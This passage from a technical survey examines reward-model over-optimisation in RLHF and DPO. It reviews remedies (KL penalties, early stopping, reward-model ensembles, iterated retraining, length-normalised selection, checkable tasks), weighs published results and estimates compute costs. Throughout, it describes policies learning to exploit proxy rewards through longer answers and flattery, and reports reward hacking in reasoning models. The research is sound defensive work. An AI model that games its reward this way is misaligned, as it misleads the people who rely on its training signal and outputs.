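Nguyen and colleagues tested the safeguard in an example with four possible actions. With a large $\beta$, the gradient of the squared term on offline data pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. As $\beta$ became very small, the agreement fell quickly, and the two gradients could partly oppose each other. Weighting each offline pair by how likely the current policy was to produce it restored the agreement. They report that the same weighting reduced over-optimisation in language models, especially when the penalty was weak, which supports their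 diagnosis.

Developers often run an offline stage before an online one, and a cautious offline stage may not make the online stage safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, offline DPO with a higher $\beta$ led to more reward hacking in later online training. Its measure of the damage was 31.1 after a low $\beta$, 43.0 after a medium one and 145.8 after a high one. The proposed reason is that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of the policy's responses and moves them outside the data the reward model learned from.

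The evidence for that mechanism is weak. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's outputs are, was almost the same after all three offline stages (0.81 to 0.82). The paper also relies on a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, but three settings would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

### When new judgements help

Most of these experiments keep the reward model fixed while the policy changes. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of online DPO in which every new pair is labelled according to the true preferences. They assume unlimited data, so the only errors come from limits on what the models can represent. They use "RLHF" to mean training a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons and then finding the best policy for that reward model.

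| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and offline DPO both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as offline or online DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | offline DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, with matching limits | RLHF and offline DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |

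Online DPO can do better in the last case because a limited model can't be accurate everywhere, so it matters which completions it learns from. Suppose extra words improve an answer up to 300 words and make it worse beyond that, but the model can only score length at a constant rate per word. If the comparisons involve answers of 100 to 200 words, the model learns that longer is better, and the policy's answers keep getting longer. If the comparisons come from the policy's current answers, the learned rate turns negative once most of them exceed 300 words, and the answers get shorter.

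Fresh pairs do not always help. Shi and colleagues construct an example where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling method designed to bring its loss closer to the RLHF objective. The reward model in this example is accurate, and the difficulty is finding the best policy that a limited model can represent. RLHF optimises for this directly, whereas DPO fits preferences and may end up with a worse policy.

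They tested the theory on GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen, but online DPO won when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. Both results match the theory, though the models are very small by current standards.

The advantage in the last case of the table depends on accurate labels for the new completions. A fixed reward model that had learned "longer is better" would keep preferring 500-word answers to 400-word ones, so online training would keep making answers longer. Accurate labels would reverse this feedback loop. In the three-response example, C would usually lose its comparisons with A and B, so training would have more evidence against C the more often the policy produced it.

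## Ways to limit exploitation, and what they add to training time

New human judgements can correct a reward model's mistakes directly, but collecting them takes time. Developers therefore usually start with remedies that need no new labels, and the most common is to limit how far the policy moves.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty produces a better policy or only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion weights against a reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off earlier but did not raise it at any given divergence, so the effect was much like stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which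 made a penalised policy look better than it was.

A rough calculation shows how $\beta$ sets the stopping point. In these experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the divergence. If it grows by one point per unit of $d$, the penalised objective is $d - \beta d^2$, which peaks at $d = 1/(2\beta)$. On the earlier example curve, gold reward peaks at $d \approx 4.5$, so a $\beta$ of 0.11 would stop the policy there. Halving $\beta$ would double the distance and lose much more gold reward than doubling $\beta$, which would halve the distance. Developers can't choose $\beta$ this way in practice because they don't know where the peak is.

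Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

Later work qualifies this result without clearly contradicting it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) used PPO to train a model with 1 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. Tuning $\beta$ raised the gold score, as expected if $\beta$ sets the stopping point, but changing the reference model made a bigger difference. Replacing it with the latest policy during the run, while keeping the same reward model, raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. That is a single run. Each replacement also loosens the penalty, as the algebra from Kim and colleagues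 showed, so some of the gain may come simply from letting the policy move further.

The penalty takes little compute because the reference model makes only one forward pass over each finished completion. With a reference model of 8 billion weights, that pass takes an H100 about 0.05 seconds for 1,024 tokens. The model occupies 16 GB of memory.

Early stopping adds no time to a training step and shortens the run, but the developer needs some measure of quality other than the proxy reward to know when to stop. That measure can take a long time to compute. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small policy through four rounds in about 35 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. They tested the policy on 2,000 prompts every 300 steps, and scoring its completions with a gold model of 7 billion weights took another 18 hours.

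### Reward-model ensembles

Different reward models make partly different mistakes, so a completion that fools one may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

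$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i,$$

$$R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i} \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses.

Suppose all five reward models give response A, the good one from the earlier example, a score of 1. Four of them give response C, the bad but overrated one, a score of 3, and the fifth correctly gives it −1.

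| Combined score | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2.20 |
| Worst case | 1 | −1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.92 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1 | 1.94 |

C still has the highest mean score. Worst-case scoring rejects it because one model scored it low for its flaw, but one model's unfairly low score can also rule out a good response. If all five models had given C a 3, it would rank first under every formula. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, such as overrating long answers when longer answers usually won the comparisons.

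Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-weight policy, 44-million-weight reward models in their main tests, and a 7-billion-weight gold model. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-$n$ sampling, all three formulas raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Up to $n = 12{,}500$, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

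Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious ensemble formulas reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering gold reward. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse than with an ensemble and the smaller penalty.

Disagreement among the reward models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the mean score moved the policy toward completions that the reward models disagreed about, and the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times. With uncertainty weighting, it grew by only about 20%. Four reward models did nearly as well as five, and clearly better than three. Ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the policy, but the same percentages may not hold for models hundreds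 of times larger.

In the main tests, the whole ensemble had 220 million weights, about a sixth as many as the policy, so it took little compute to run. Today's reward models are often as large as the policy. In the 100-second step, running five of them one after another raises scoring from 10 seconds to 50 and the whole step to 140. Running them in parallel keeps the step at 100 seconds but requires hardware for four more models. Five models with 8 billion weights each occupy 80 GB, compared with 16 GB for one. If they have their own GPUs, they can also score completions during generation, as in OPPO, which would hide part of the delay.

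The extra reward models need to be trained only once. Ackermann and colleagues took 42 minutes to train one with 1 billion weights on eight A100s, so four more would add 168 minutes to a run whose policy training took 507 minutes.

A developer can avoid the extra scoring time by averaging the reward models' weights into one model. Wolf and colleagues tried this with reward models from successive rounds of training, and it did about as well as averaging their scores. However, a merged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer penalise disagreement between the models.

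### Retraining the reward model on new judgements

An ensemble trained on old comparisons can still be wrong about completions that none of its members was trained on. Iterated RLHF deals with this by having people compare the policy's latest completions, retraining the reward model on their choices, and training the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their law for gold reward to predict the benefit. Suppose a run moves a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the original curve from its beginning, the total gain is

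$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k.$$

The final term, $b\,d \ln k$, is the benefit of retraining. It offsets the $b$ term but does not affect $a$, so retraining would not recover the value lost to noise in the scores.

The prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Setting the derivative to zero shows where these assumptions lead:

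$$d_k^* = k\,e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_k(d_k^*) = k\,b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The best distance and the reward at that distance both grow in proportion to $k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 for one round, 7.2 for four rounds and 179 for a hundred. Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so the last figure would mean answers 179 standard deviations better than the initial policy's, which can't happen. As the policy improves there is less left to gain, so $a$ has to shrink. Very short rounds also stay close to the starting point, where the law is unreliable. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

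Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with a policy of 410 million weights and reward models of 70 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, labelled by the gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but more slowly after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth, gold reward stayed positive at that distance for policies that started each round from the original model.

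Part of the gain came from having more data. The best method trained each reward model on the comparisons from its own round and all earlier ones, so the fourth model had four times as many as the first. Training only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also gave a large improvement over the first round, which suggests that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. The first reward model was probably easy to improve on, though, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

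Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy and it over-optimised in the second round, better reward models did not help it recover. Its average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. The law depends on each round building on the one before, and that assumption fails here. Restarting avoids the problem, but four rounds then require four complete runs of policy training.

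Those experiments used simulated labels, so they leave out the slowest part of the process, which is collecting judgements from people. Suppose each round needs 5,000 comparisons and a person takes two minutes over each. That is 167 hours of labelling, or a little over 8 hours for 20 people. Three extra rounds add 25 working hours, while 600 training updates at 100 seconds each take only 17. The hardware can run other jobs during labelling, but the training run cannot continue. A developer could avoid this wait by using a strong language model as the judge, but the policy can then learn to exploit that model's mistakes instead.

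### Reusing the old judgements

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model without any new labels. To make it most accurate on the completions that the policy now produces, they give each old comparison an importance ratio as its weight in the reward model's loss:

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)},$$

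where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model that generated the comparisons. If both completions are now twice as likely as they were, the pair counts four times as much. The method needs the probabilities under $\pi_{\text{start}}$, which rules out comparisons from unknown models. It also can't supply evidence about a kind of completion that the old comparisons don't contain.

The policy trained in three stages, with a newly weighted reward model for the second and third. The latest policy also became the reference model before each new stage. The table gives win rates against the datasets' own responses, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge.

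| Policy and task | One reward model throughout | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several runs.

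The weights probably did not cause the improvement. To stop a few pairs from dominating the loss, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 and also limited the largest ones. With those settings, no pair's weight could rise by even 1%, and a pair that had become $e^{50}$ times less likely would still have a weight of 0.95, so the reward model was training on almost the original loss. In the test with Pythia-1B described above, changing only the reference model produced about two thirds of the full method's gain. A newly trained reward model may also make different errors from the last one, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining with equal weights would test that explanation, but the reported ablations do not include it.

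The recipe increased training time by only 19%, from 549 minutes to 653. Standard training's 549 minutes included 42 for the reward model. Each of the two retrainings added 52 minutes, including ten to calculate the weights.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another method, DIAL, that adapts the reward model to the policy's current completions during PPO. The paper reports that DIAL trains faster and does better on the true reward than PPO with a fixed reward model.

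### Controlling length

Some errors are familiar enough that developers can correct them directly. The best known is a bias toward long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues list three options: train a reward model with less length bias, add a length penalty to the loss, or consider length when choosing which saved version of the policy to keep. They chose the last because it was the simplest. They computed a length-normalised reward for each saved version on about 470 held-out prompts and kept the version with the highest value.

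They do not give a formula, and different formulas can favour different versions of the model. The obvious method is to divide the score by the number of tokens. Suppose one version averages a score of 1 with 200 tokens and a later one averages 2 with 300. Division favours the later version, at 0.0067 per token against 0.0050. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the reward model's preferences, but it reverses this result, giving the later version 0.040 per token and the earlier one 0.055. Subtracting a fixed amount per token avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every score then leaves the order unchanged. At 0.005 points per token, the earlier version's adjusted score is 0 and the later one's is 0.5. The developer then has to estimate how many points the reward model awards for length alone.

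Either way, the selection happens after training, so it can reject a version with bloated answers but can't produce a concise one if every saved version is bloated. The more serious weakness is that Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for training and selection. Selection corrects only the length bias, so if the policy has learned to flatter the user and the reward model scores flattery highly, the most flattering version will score well in both. A different reward model would be a better check if it didn't share the same biases.

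The chosen versions did well on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which are both designed to correct for length or style, so the method seems adequate for its narrow purpose. It also adds little training time. If the held-out set takes as long to generate and score as one training batch, testing every 50 updates adds 70 seconds to every 5,000 seconds of training, or 1.4%.

### Mixing in checkable tasks

A policy cannot exploit a reward model on prompts where a program decides the reward. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a policy on 100,000 maths problems and 50,000 chat requests, mixing both kinds in every batch. A program scored the maths answers and a reward model scored the chat responses. This joint run reached 57.3% on Math500, compared with 35.0% after training on chat alone.

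The joint policy scored 57.1 on ArenaHard, with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 50.4 for the chat-only policy. The researchers suggest that a checkable reward helps because these chat benchmarks include some maths and code. But some of the chat improvement may come from more prompts and longer training, since the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, while the joint run could last up to 15,000 updates.

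When the two kinds of training ran one after the other, the policy kept its maths gains only if the maths training came last. Training in that order also gave an ArenaHard score of 62.3, which was higher than the score from joint training.

Mixing protects the skills that the program tests. The reward model still has all its flaws on the chat prompts, and rewarding correct maths answers does not train the policy to stop padding essays or flattering users. The extra prompts also need more generation. About half of the maths problems in each batch produced no usable pair. The researchers increased the GPUs reserved for generation from 8 to 16 for the combined runs, which raised the total from 40 to 48.

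### Costs of each remedy

The table uses the 100-second step and models with 8 billion weights unless it names a source.

| Remedy | What it limits | Added time | Added memory, hardware or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | distance from the reference model | one forward pass per completion | 16 GB |
| Early stopping | training past the peak | none per step, but quality checks can be slow (18 hours beside 35 of training for Wolf and colleagues) | an independent judge |
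| Five reward models | errors that the models do not share | 40 seconds per step in sequence, little in parallel | 64 GB, plus GPUs for four more models if they run in parallel |
| New judgements each round | errors on the policy's current completions | about 8 hours of labelling per round in the example, plus retraining | 5,000 labels per round in the example |
| Retraining on old judgements | the same errors, if the old comparisons cover them | 19% of the whole run for Ackermann and colleagues | no new labels |
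| Length-normalised selection | long answers in the version that the developer keeps | about 1.4% | a held-out set of prompts |
| Checkable tasks in the mixture | damage to skills that a program can test | more completions to generate | 20% more GPUs for Lanchantin and colleagues, and problems with known answers |
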